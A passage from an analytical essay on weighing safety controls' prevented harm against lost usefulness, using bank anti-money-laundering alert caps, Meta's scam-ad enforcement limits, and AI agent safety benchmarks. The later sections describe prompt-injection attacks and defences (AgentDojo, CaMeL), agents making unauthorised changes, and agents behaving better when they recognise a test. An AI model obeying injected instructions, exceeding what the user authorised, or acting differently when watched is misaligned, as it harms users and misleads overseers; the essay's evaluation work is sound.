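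The table gives the results of the bank's tests, together with two later checks.

| When | What was examined | Share worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2009 | 47 items less than 10% outside the alert threshold | 17 (36%) |
| Year to November 2011 | Samples from four Queries | 30% to 80%, depending on the Query |
| 2014, by a consultant | 68 accounts flagged in 2013 but below the alert limits | 26 (38%) "productive or potentially productive" |
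| Review after 2015 | 24,179 additional alerts | 2,121 (8.8%) |

The 2009 memo gives the first rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The sample was so small that the true rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Even 24% would have been a strong reason to examine more alerts. FinCEN gives an average rate of 50% for the year to November 2011.

To estimate a false negative rate from these percentages, the bank would also have needed to know how many alerts lay below the cut-off. Suppose investigators examine the top 500 alerts and file 200 SARs, and another 300 alerts fall just below the cut-off. If 15 of a sample of 30 from those 300 deserve a report, the bank is probably missing about 150 reports out of 350, or 43%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate could be anywhere from a third to a half. It would be higher if the software fails to flag some laundering at all.

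Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts. Around April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument based it on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold, and didn't account for the delay before they crossed it.

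According to the agreed statement of facts, the main reason was the high SAR rates, which the bank was not addressing because of limited resources. The employee who wrote the minutes left this reason out, partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, might ask to see the minutes.

U.S. Bank's compliance managers knew what they were missing, unlike developers who see only benchmark scores. But acting on the tests would have meant hiring people, and ending the tests saved work. The bank paid for every investigation, while most of the harm from missed laundering fell on other people unless a regulator found out.

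### The missed reports and the penalties

An OCC examiner began asking about the alert limits in early 2014, and the bank removed the remaining caps that year. Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions and filed the 2,121 late SARs in the table. They covered transactions worth $719 million, or about $339,000 per report.

The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of these reports. Most of the others concerned high-risk customers and Western Union transfers by non-customers, which the bank's software didn't monitor. Each part of the review covered only about six months. At the same rate over five years, the limits would have caused the bank to miss around 15,000 reports, though this is a rough figure because the bank was smaller at the start.

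A much smaller share of alerts led to a SAR in the review than in the bank's tests. This is expected when investigators look further below the old cut-off, though the review also covered activity that the Queries had never examined. The bank's tests showed that it should lower its thresholds, but not by how much, because they sampled only items close to the cut-off.

U.S. Bancorp (2018), the bank's parent company, put the total penalty at $613 million. This included $453 million in forfeited money, $75 million for the OCC and $70 million for FinCEN, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but counted the company's other payments towards that amount. The Federal Reserve received the remaining $15 million, BankBeat reported. Prosecutors agreed to drop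 two criminal charges after two years if the company kept to the agreement.

The total is a poor measure of the harm done by the alert limits, because the case also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. Prosecutors planned to recommend that the forfeited money go to Tucker's victims. In 2011 the software raised an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother, but an analyst closed it without filing a suspicious activity report, a mistake that a lower alert threshold would not have prevented.

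By 2018, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, knew about the U.S. Bank case and still made a similar mistake. One of its senior compliance executives told an internal committee that U.S. Bank had ignored or stopped its below-threshold testing, whereas TD tested activity below each of its own thresholds. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the start of 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. From 2018 to 2022, it tested one of about 40 monitoring rules this way.

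TD expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although the US bank's profits had risen by about 26%. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that two of the responsible executives listed staying within the flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their self-assessments. (TD has neither admitted nor denied the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea.)

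The budget affected which changes TD made to its software. When TD reviewed its rules for transactions with high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries from the rules but not add any. Adding every high-risk country to the ATM rules would have increased ATM alerts by more than 250%.

Much of the problem lay outside the thresholds. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software didn't monitor 92% of its transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Unmonitored transactions produce no false positives, and below-threshold testing can't reveal what they contain. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Fortune (2024) put the combined penalties at $3.1 billion.

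Better software would not have prevented all of this, because in one case TD's staff saw the danger without any alert. A launderer brought in so much cash that one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

### The banks' side

The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), so about 96% of the alerts led to no report. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement typically made follow-up inquiries on 4% of SARs.

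The work is also slow. Banks in another of the institute's surveys spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, compared with the government's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically hears nothing after it files a SAR. Banks therefore have little idea which reports were useful and can't easily estimate L.

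These are good arguments for fewer low-value alerts, but they do little to excuse U.S. Bank. The alerts it ignored were far more productive than the industry average of 4%, and even the additional alerts in the later review were about twice as productive as that average.

The low rate of follow-up is a more serious objection, because it suggests that a missed report may do little harm. Suppose every examination took 21.41 hours at $75 an hour, or about $1,600. Half of the unexamined alerts deserved a report, so by leaving them unexamined the bank was treating each missed report as doing less than $3,200 of harm. If only 4% of reports are useful, the bank's choice would be reasonable as long as each useful report prevents less than $80,000 of harm. Nobody has published a good estimate of that harm. But most examinations take much less time, and law enforcement can use a report without contacting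 the bank, so the real break-even figure is probably much lower than $80,000. The law also doesn't let a bank skip reports because it doubts their value.

FinCEN (2026) has since proposed a rule that would give banks more freedom to move resources from lower risks to higher ones. *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear whether the rule would change much in practice.

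### What a defensible cap would need

A temporary cap can be reasonable, because hiring and training investigators takes time, and alerts they can't get to wait in a queue. TD, for example, had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. Until new staff arrive, the best a bank can do is investigate its riskiest alerts first. But U.S. Bank kept its caps for at least five years, which was long enough to hire more investigators.

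The bank would also have to divide its investigators' time well. Its tests just below the cut-off found SAR rates of 30% for one Query and 80% for another. If the reports were equally important, the bank could have found more suspicious activity without hiring anyone by moving time from the first Query to the second.

To keep a temporary cap from becoming permanent, the bank could decide in advance which test result would require more staff or a lower threshold. If examining an alert costs $150 and missing a report costs $3,000, that point is a SAR rate of 5% just below the cut-off. A result like 17 out of 47 would settle the matter at once. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 5% would take a sample of about 200. Some of the sample should come from well below the cut-off, to show how far the threshold needs to move. (AI developers could sample requests below a classifier's threshold in the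 same way.)

The results also need to reach somebody who can pay for more investigators. In 2013, U.S. Bank's new compliance managers warned of the alert caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive. The executive who had overseen the programme since 2007 reviewed the draft and removed the warning.

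## Meta's limit on revenue lost to scam enforcement

U.S. Bank capped its alerts to save investigators' time. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, limited how much revenue its staff could give up by acting against advertisers who looked like scammers.

Most of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. According to the documents, Meta showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads (those with clear signs of fraud) a day in late 2024 and earned about $7 billion a year from them. It projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta calls that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give Reuters a corrected figure.

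### A limit that counts correct bans

According to a February document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that might cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of 2025. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit covered both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake.

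Like U.S. Bank's cap on alerts, Meta's limit counted correct decisions as well as mistakes. Better accuracy would let the team remove more scams before reaching the $135 million limit, but even a perfect detector would eventually reach it. The limit equals about 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure.

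Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, says that giving up $135 million would barely reduce a $16 billion problem. The $135 million is a six-month limit and the $16 billion is a year's revenue, but doubling the limit hardly changes the result.

Meta sells ad space by auction, so when it removes an ad, another advertiser can take the space. If the replacement pays 90% as much, the team could remove $1.35 billion of scam ads before Meta lost $135 million. Reuters doesn't say whether Meta's figure accounted for replacement ads. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That would have been hard within the limit unless other ads replaced most of the lost revenue.

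Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. The planned cut gives his account some support. The manager's message suggests that staff treated the figure as a real constraint, though they may have been able to exceed it with permission.

### The 95% threshold

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Under the expected-loss rule, a ban is worthwhile once the chance of fraud reaches c / (c + L), where c is now the cost of a wrong ban and L the loss from a missed scammer. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives c = 19L, so the threshold is right only if a wrong ban costs 19 times as much as a missed scammer.

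The table applies the same calculation to lower levels of certainty, assuming that Meta's systems estimate them accurately.

| Certainty of fraud | Scammers among 100 such advertisers | Cost of a wrong ban at which banning them breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 missed scammer |
| 80% | 80 | 4 missed scammers |
| 90% | 90 | 9 missed scammers |
| 95% | 95 | 19 missed scammers |

Scammers expect to take more from their victims than they spend on ads, so a scammer who spends $1,000 probably costs victims more than $1,000. The threshold is right only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser with the same budget would cost more than $19,000.

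That is possible in some cases. A small shop that finds its customers through Instagram could go out of business after a ban. A ban also prevents little harm if the scammer returns the next day under another name, and opening a new account takes little more than a name and a birthdate. To justify the ratio, Meta would need to know how much wrongly banned businesses lose before they get their accounts back, how much victims lose to advertisers just below the threshold, and how soon banned scammers open new accounts. Its replies to Reuters include none of these figures.

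Meta made suspected scammers who fell below the 95% threshold pay more to win ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". If the higher prices prevented half the harm and cost honest advertisers nothing, the threshold would be right when a wrong ban does 9.5 times as much harm as a missed scammer.

Stone said tests of the penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Uren objects that Meta profits from the penalties scammers pay, which gives it a reason to keep risky advertisers. The test results suggest that Meta earned slightly less than it would have at normal prices, but it may still have earned more than if it had banned the risky advertisers.

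Meta was also more lenient toward big customers, according to the documents. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Wrongly banning a large advertiser costs more, but a large scammer also reaches more victims. If both losses grow in proportion to spending, the best threshold for a ban is the same for large and small advertisers.

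### Whose losses count

A missed scammer costs victims money but earns Meta money. A November 2024 document stated that revenue from the legally riskier scam ads would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Another gave expected penalties of up to $1 billion. If Meta had counted only revenue and fines, L would have been negative and Meta would have had no reason to ban anyone.

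Meta banned some advertisers, so it must have given weight to something besides the lost revenue. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that scams undermine trust in its advertising, on which the whole business depends. Lost trust harms the company, but its loss may be much smaller than the victims' losses.

Scam ads also hurt honest advertisers. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (May 2026) alleged that scammers drive up auction prices and take space from legitimate ads. Penalty bids should reduce this harm compared with normal prices, but a ban would reduce it more.

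### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them abroad. In 2024 these ads brought Meta more than $18 billion, over a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, and during the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

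Then Meta asked the team to pause its work. A document from late 2024 attributes this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, started accepting new Chinese ad agencies again and shelved other measures that had looked effective in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

Meta thus loosened a control after measuring its benefit. At 2024 sales, a fall of ten percentage points equals about $920 million of banned ads every six months, nearly seven times the limit in the February document. The revenue lost to a similar crackdown in 2025 would have exceeded that limit unless other ads replaced most of it.

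The percentages are based on what advertisers paid, whether for a casino ad or an investment fraud, so they don't measure harm directly. They also don't show how many honest Chinese advertisers the team blocked, and a high number would have been a good reason for the team to change its methods.

But the documents repeatedly mention revenue. Meta readmitted Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue, and half of the $240 million a year in advertising from newly verified agencies broke Meta's safety rules. In May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in the previous month. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month.

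More than 75% of the spending on those banned ads came from accounts with special protection, which Meta called "mistake prevention". When its software flagged an ad from one of these accounts, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. The wait had the same drawback as Uber's braking delay. According to one document, it gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

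Stone said Meta had always intended the China team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband, but had told it to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's statement that the teams doubled their goal for reducing scams. He told Reuters that Meta had again stopped verifying new Chinese agencies in late 2024, and that over 18 months its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. He said the figures for the 800 accounts were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

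Moving staff from China to worldwide work could reduce total harm if they stopped more scams elsewhere. But Meta believed about a quarter of all its ads for scams and banned products came from China, and the team had just halved those ads' share of Chinese revenue. In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and chose to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this let Meta concentrate on the most serious risks worldwide. But the rise from 9% to 16% is hard to reconcile with a redoubled effort in China.

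Rob Leathern, a former head of business integrity at Meta, suggested a simpler control to Lazarus. Meta could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the agencies that stay above a set rate.

### Meta's evidence of progress

Stone called Reuters' account "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

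The fall in reports is the better evidence, because users file fewer reports when they see fewer scams. But they may also stop reporting if Meta doesn't act on their reports. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that in 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of scam messages. Those reports weren't about ads, but having them ignored or rejected could discourage people from reporting either kind of scam.

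Meta removes more scam ads when it catches a larger share of them, but also when scammers submit more. Platformer points out that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, which could reflect better detection, more scams or a different way of counting. Meta later said it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out scam ads that Meta never removed.

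A better measure would be the share of ads shown to users that are scams. No platform publishes it, according to Platformer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives this kind of figure for violent content and nudity, but for scam ads it reports only removals. Meta promises fuller data in future reports.

Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, for obvious scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the regulators were likely to use, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone replied that this also removes the ads from the platform, so the work did prevent some harm. But after the deletions, the results of those searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

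### Identity checks in Taiwan

Meta also considered checking the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which is 32 times the 0.15% limit. According to the documents, the company decided to accept universal checks only where the law required them. Stone disputed that Meta acts only when forced.

In 2024, Taiwan ordered the checks and told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, which meant that missed scams would cost Meta money as well as their victims. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so the company complied.

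In Meta's own tests, identity checks reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in markets that required the checks, but its systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. A test confined to Taiwan would measure the harm prevented there without measuring the harm that moved abroad.

Meta (2026) has since promised that verified advertisers will bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The remaining 10% is supposed to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Checking the riskiest advertisers first makes sense, but a target based on revenue could leave many scammers unverified if each spends little.

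### Courts and regulators since the reports

In June 2026, a US federal judge threw out a suit against Meta over fraudulent Facebook ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed two proposed class actions against the company over schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million. That judge relied on a ruling that federal securities law bars such state-law claims, so the dismissals don't settle whether Meta's enforcement was adequate.

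Meta also invokes Section 230, a US law that often protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it did so in a case over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America disputes that the law gives Meta such broad immunity. If Meta wins these arguments, it will have less financial reason to count victims' losses when it sets its thresholds.

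Santa Clara County's complaint against Meta cites the 0.15% limit and the end of the China team as evidence that the company put revenue before safety. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over this conduct, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. Both cases draw on Reuters' reporting, so they don't independently confirm what the documents say.

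In its own investigation, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or taken effective measures against them. It announced the findings on 3 December in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) and recommended identity checks for advertisers and easier ways to report scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion at the 2025 level. Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion.

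## Tests that count prevented harm

Meta's revenue limit accounted for the cost of enforcement to the company but not for what enforcement saved the victims. AI developers can measure both the harm a safety control prevents and the usefulness it takes away, but few tests combine the two. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026), Li, Fung and colleagues classified 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. They found that 24 (60%) measure only unsafe behaviour, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests for over-refusal.

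An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a safety-only benchmark. Adding a capability benchmark only partly fixes this because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, its tasks rarely trigger a control.

The choice of safety benchmark also matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, the rankings had almost nothing in common. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 4% on AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, but it followed hidden malicious instructions in nearly every case sampled from AgentDojo. Grok 4.20's rates were 74% on AgentHarm and 40% on AgentDojo. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test for different dangers, so a developer needs a test of the particular harm a control is meant to stop.

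### Separate scores for usefulness and security

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. After each run, a program checks the simulated bank for both outcomes. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 such attacks, and gives three scores:

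- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share it completes under attack, without harmful side effects
- the share of attacks that succeed

The three scores show differences between defences that a single score would hide. Several defences raised the score on ordinary tasks, perhaps because they reminded the model of the user's request. A detector that stopped the agent at any sign of an injection had so many false positives that the agent became much less useful. In a later test, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), adding this kind of detector cut one model's score under attack from 61% to 32%.

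The best defence in the original study was a tool filter, which cut the attackers' success rate to 7.5%. Before it reads any outside material, the agent decides which tools the task requires and gives up the rest. An agent that has to summarise emails keeps only the tool for reading them, so it can't follow a hidden instruction to send one. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools the task requires are also enough to carry out the attack.

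CaMeL, a stricter defence, works out the steps from the user's request alone, so text in an email can fill in a value but can't add or change a step. It also restricts where each piece of data may go. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that agents complete 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

A rule that no control may lower the benchmark score by more than one point would exclude CaMeL, however much damage attacks do. Suppose a failed task costs $20, a successful attack costs $5,000, and a quarter of attacks succeed against an unprotected agent. CaMeL's seven extra failures per 100 tasks would then cost an average of $1.40 per task, while each attack on an unprotected agent would cause an expected loss of $1,250. If CaMeL stops every attack, it is worth using when more than about one task in 900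 contains an attack. The developer has to estimate the attack rate from real traffic, because AgentDojo's designers chose how many attacks to include.

Security scores can also overstate how well a defence works. Researchers can easily build a defence that stops one attack but fails against the next, so Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to let others add new attacks. For example, repeating the user's request after every tool call worked fairly well, but an attacker could tell the model to ignore later instructions. In a few cases, usefulness scores under attack understate a defence's performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a case where the attacker's text had replaced the contents of a bill, so no agent could have paid it correctly.

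Low capability can also be mistaken for safety. In AgentDojo, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because less capable models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. A control that makes an agent less competent could therefore appear to protect it well.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin. In a risky task, the agent might have to install a package that secretly sends credentials to an outside server. The twin requires the same kind of work without the trap, and the risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent passes the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins but still caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. The second figure doesn't measure how often it fails in everyday work, because every risky task contains a trap,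 and the designers tried to make each trap one that a small model would fall into.

### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, use a joint metric called Completion under Policy, or CuP:

CuP = tasks completed with no policy violation ÷ all tasks

The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business web applications, with 3,057 policies attached. One policy requires the agent to ask before it deletes a customer record, and another forbids it to make up missing data. An agent that completes the task but breaks either rule gets no credit.

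| Agent | Tasks completed | CuP | Completions without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on those with five or more, while the ordinary completion rate barely changed. Levy and colleagues also used a more lenient standard than a real employer would, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. When they required a clean completion on every attempt, the best agent scored 5.0%.

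WebVoyager had the highest share of completions that broke no policy among the three agents, at four-fifths. Levy and colleagues attribute this to its weakness, because it seldom got far enough into a task for a policy to apply. A capable agent that breaks rules and a harmless one that can't do the work could both have a CuP of 10.3%, and a developer would have to fix different things in each case.

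CuP has a more serious weakness as a test of controls, which is that it gives a score of zero both to an agent that stops safely and to one that deletes the database. The agent in the earlier example passes 75 tasks safely and five by a harmful shortcut, and gives up whenever a control blocks it. Its ordinary score is 80 and its CuP is 75. A perfect control, which stops only the five shortcuts, leaves CuP at 75. The loose control, which stops four of them but also blocks 0.4% of the safe passes, lowers it to 74.7.

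CuP removes the reward for harmful shortcuts, but a control that stops them raises the score only if the agent then finds a safe way to finish. On CuP alone, having no control would score the same as the perfect control and higher than the loose one. A developer who uses CuP should also publish the number of violations, including those in tasks the agent failed.

### Checking what else the agent changed

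Many benchmarks check only that the requested change took place. *OpenApps* (2025) gives the example of an agent that buys the right flight but also sends the user's card details to a third party. It checks the complete state of the simulated apps instead.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the task is complete and flags any change not on the list. If the user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on an internal ticket, the comment counts as a violation.

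Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained an unauthorised change. In most of these, the request was ambiguous and the agent guessed instead of asking. When the request was clear, the share was 4.1%. Completion rates were a poor guide to the risk. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

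Some runs both failed and did damage, and CuP would score these the same as harmless failures. Runs that did both made up 7.0% of all Kimi K2.5 runs.

The study also tested a control, an instruction to confirm before acting. On 115 of the tasks, it cut unauthorised changes by three models by 52–71%, but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark would show only the drop in completed tasks. If a model makes 20 unauthorised changes per 100 tasks, the instruction prevents roughly 10 to 14 of them, so it is worth using if an unauthorised change does about twice as much harm as an unfinished task. The real loss is probably smaller, because a user could answer the agent's question and let it finish.

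The results depend on who decides what the user authorised and on which changes count. Three outside reviewers examined a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but reached no majority on others. They also thought that only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous requests required a clarifying question. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall violation rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

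A check of the final state can also miss harm. If an agent leaks a password and then deletes the message, its own files may not show the leak. Feng and colleagues therefore set up a dummy server to receive stolen data and checked the server's log. The opposite mistake is to reward an agent for changing nothing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark that counted empty responses as successes.

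### Planted dangers

Unlike benchmarks, which take place outside normal work, a method called threat image projection tests airport security screeners while they work. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and managers would have no way to measure their performance. At many airports, screeners who miss too many planted images have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

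*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threat images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The ratings suggested that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays and 8% of images of bags.

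Screeners who recognise a planted image as fake can catch it without being good at finding weapons. If they caught all of the 34% that were unrealistic, their success rate on the realistic images would be about 82%, which is still high but lower than 88%.

The study that tested 1,053 people with a planted dangerous command applied the same idea to Claude Code's approval prompts. Developers can also plant such commands among the actions that a classifier or human reviewer checks. They should use fake credentials and disposable systems so that a missed command harms nobody.

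Planting harmful actions solves the shortage of harmful cases. With 300 planted actions for each setting in the worked example, the developer would expect the strict setting to miss about 15 and the middle one about 36. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones, though. If they are more obvious, the developer will underestimate how many real cases reviewers miss. Planting cases can also improve reviewers' performance, because people are better at finding threats that appear more often. This makes planting a useful safety measure, but it also means the measured rate doesn't apply to reviewers who never see planted cases.

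### Agents that recognise a test

An AI agent may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which can make a control look less useful than it is. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10 of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognises 60% of test tasks and does no harm in those. The developer will see four harmful actions per 100 test tasks. A control that stops 90% of harmful actions will then appear to prevent 3.6 per 100 tasks, although it would prevent nine in ordinary tasks, and it will block just as much harmless work in the test. A fair comparison of prevented harm with blocked work would therefore favour a control that is too weak.

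Feng and colleagues try to prevent this by removing obvious signs of a test, such as names that identify the benchmark. A developer can also run the control on recordings of harmful actions from past sessions. The agent can't change what it has already done, so the test gives a reliable error rate for those actions. However, a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. It might have tried another way to cause the same harm.

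### Logging, sampling and random assignment

A developer can test a control on real traffic by logging what it would block, without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this for a month with its 2026 classifiers. Users lose no work, and reviewers can sort the flagged cases into harmful and harmless. In the worked example, the middle setting would flag 2,086 actions a day, of which 88 are harmful.

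However, those 88 actions go ahead. Logging without blocking is therefore suitable for a new control only while an older one stays in force. Logging also can't show how people and agents would respond to a block.

Evaluators can estimate the base rate by combining the log with planted cases. If the control misses 12% of planted cases, the 88 harmful actions it flagged are 88% of the total, so the total is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.

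The log contains nothing about actions the control would have allowed. Reviewers can find those by examining a sample from below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did until 2012. This takes more work when harmful cases are rarer. In the worked example, 5,994 harmless actions and seven harmful ones lie between the middle threshold and the strict one. A random sample of 600 would usually contain one harmful action or none. Reviewers could check a larger share of the riskiest commands, such as deletions, and estimate the total from what they find. If they check one deletion in ten and find three harmful ones, they would estimate 30 harmful deletions in total.

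None of these methods shows directly whether people are better off with the control. To find out, a developer can randomly assign users to versions with and without it and compare what happens to them. Random assignment avoids the problem with Anthropic's usage data on auto mode, where people chose the mode to suit their work. The developer still has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test of the HH update measured user approval and did not detect the flattery.

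Random assignment raises an ethical problem when one version is expected to let more harm through. A developer would need about 270,000 actions under each of the strict and middle settings to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference in misses, even if it learned of every miss. Over that many actions, the middle setting would let through about 19 more harmful ones than the strict setting would. Some of the people harmed might be customers or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

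Medical researchers assign treatments at random when they are unsure which is better. A developer that loosens a control usually expects more harm and is unsure only whether the work saved justifies it, so the case for an experiment is weaker. The developer can more easily defend a trial that keeps the existing protection for everyone and gives a random half an additional control first. It should also leave out the most severe harms and decide in advance when to stop.

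### Net benefit

Once a developer has these numbers, it can combine them in a measure called net benefit, which medical researchers use to compare diagnostic tests:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · (c/L)

TP is the number of harmful actions the control blocks, FP is the number of harmless ones it blocks, and n is the total number of actions. As before, c is the cost of a false positive and L is the loss from a missed harm. Multiplying FP by c/L puts false positives on the same scale as prevented harms. If c is $2 and L is $5,000, 2,500 false positives cancel out one prevented harm.

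In the worked example, the strict setting blocks 95 harmful actions and 7,992 harmless ones out of 100,000. Its net benefit is 0.00095 − 0.07992 × 0.0004, or about 0.000918. The loose setting blocks 80 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones, for a net benefit of about 0.000798. The strict setting's net benefit is higher by 0.00012, equivalent to 12 prevented harms per 100,000 actions, or about $60,000 a day.

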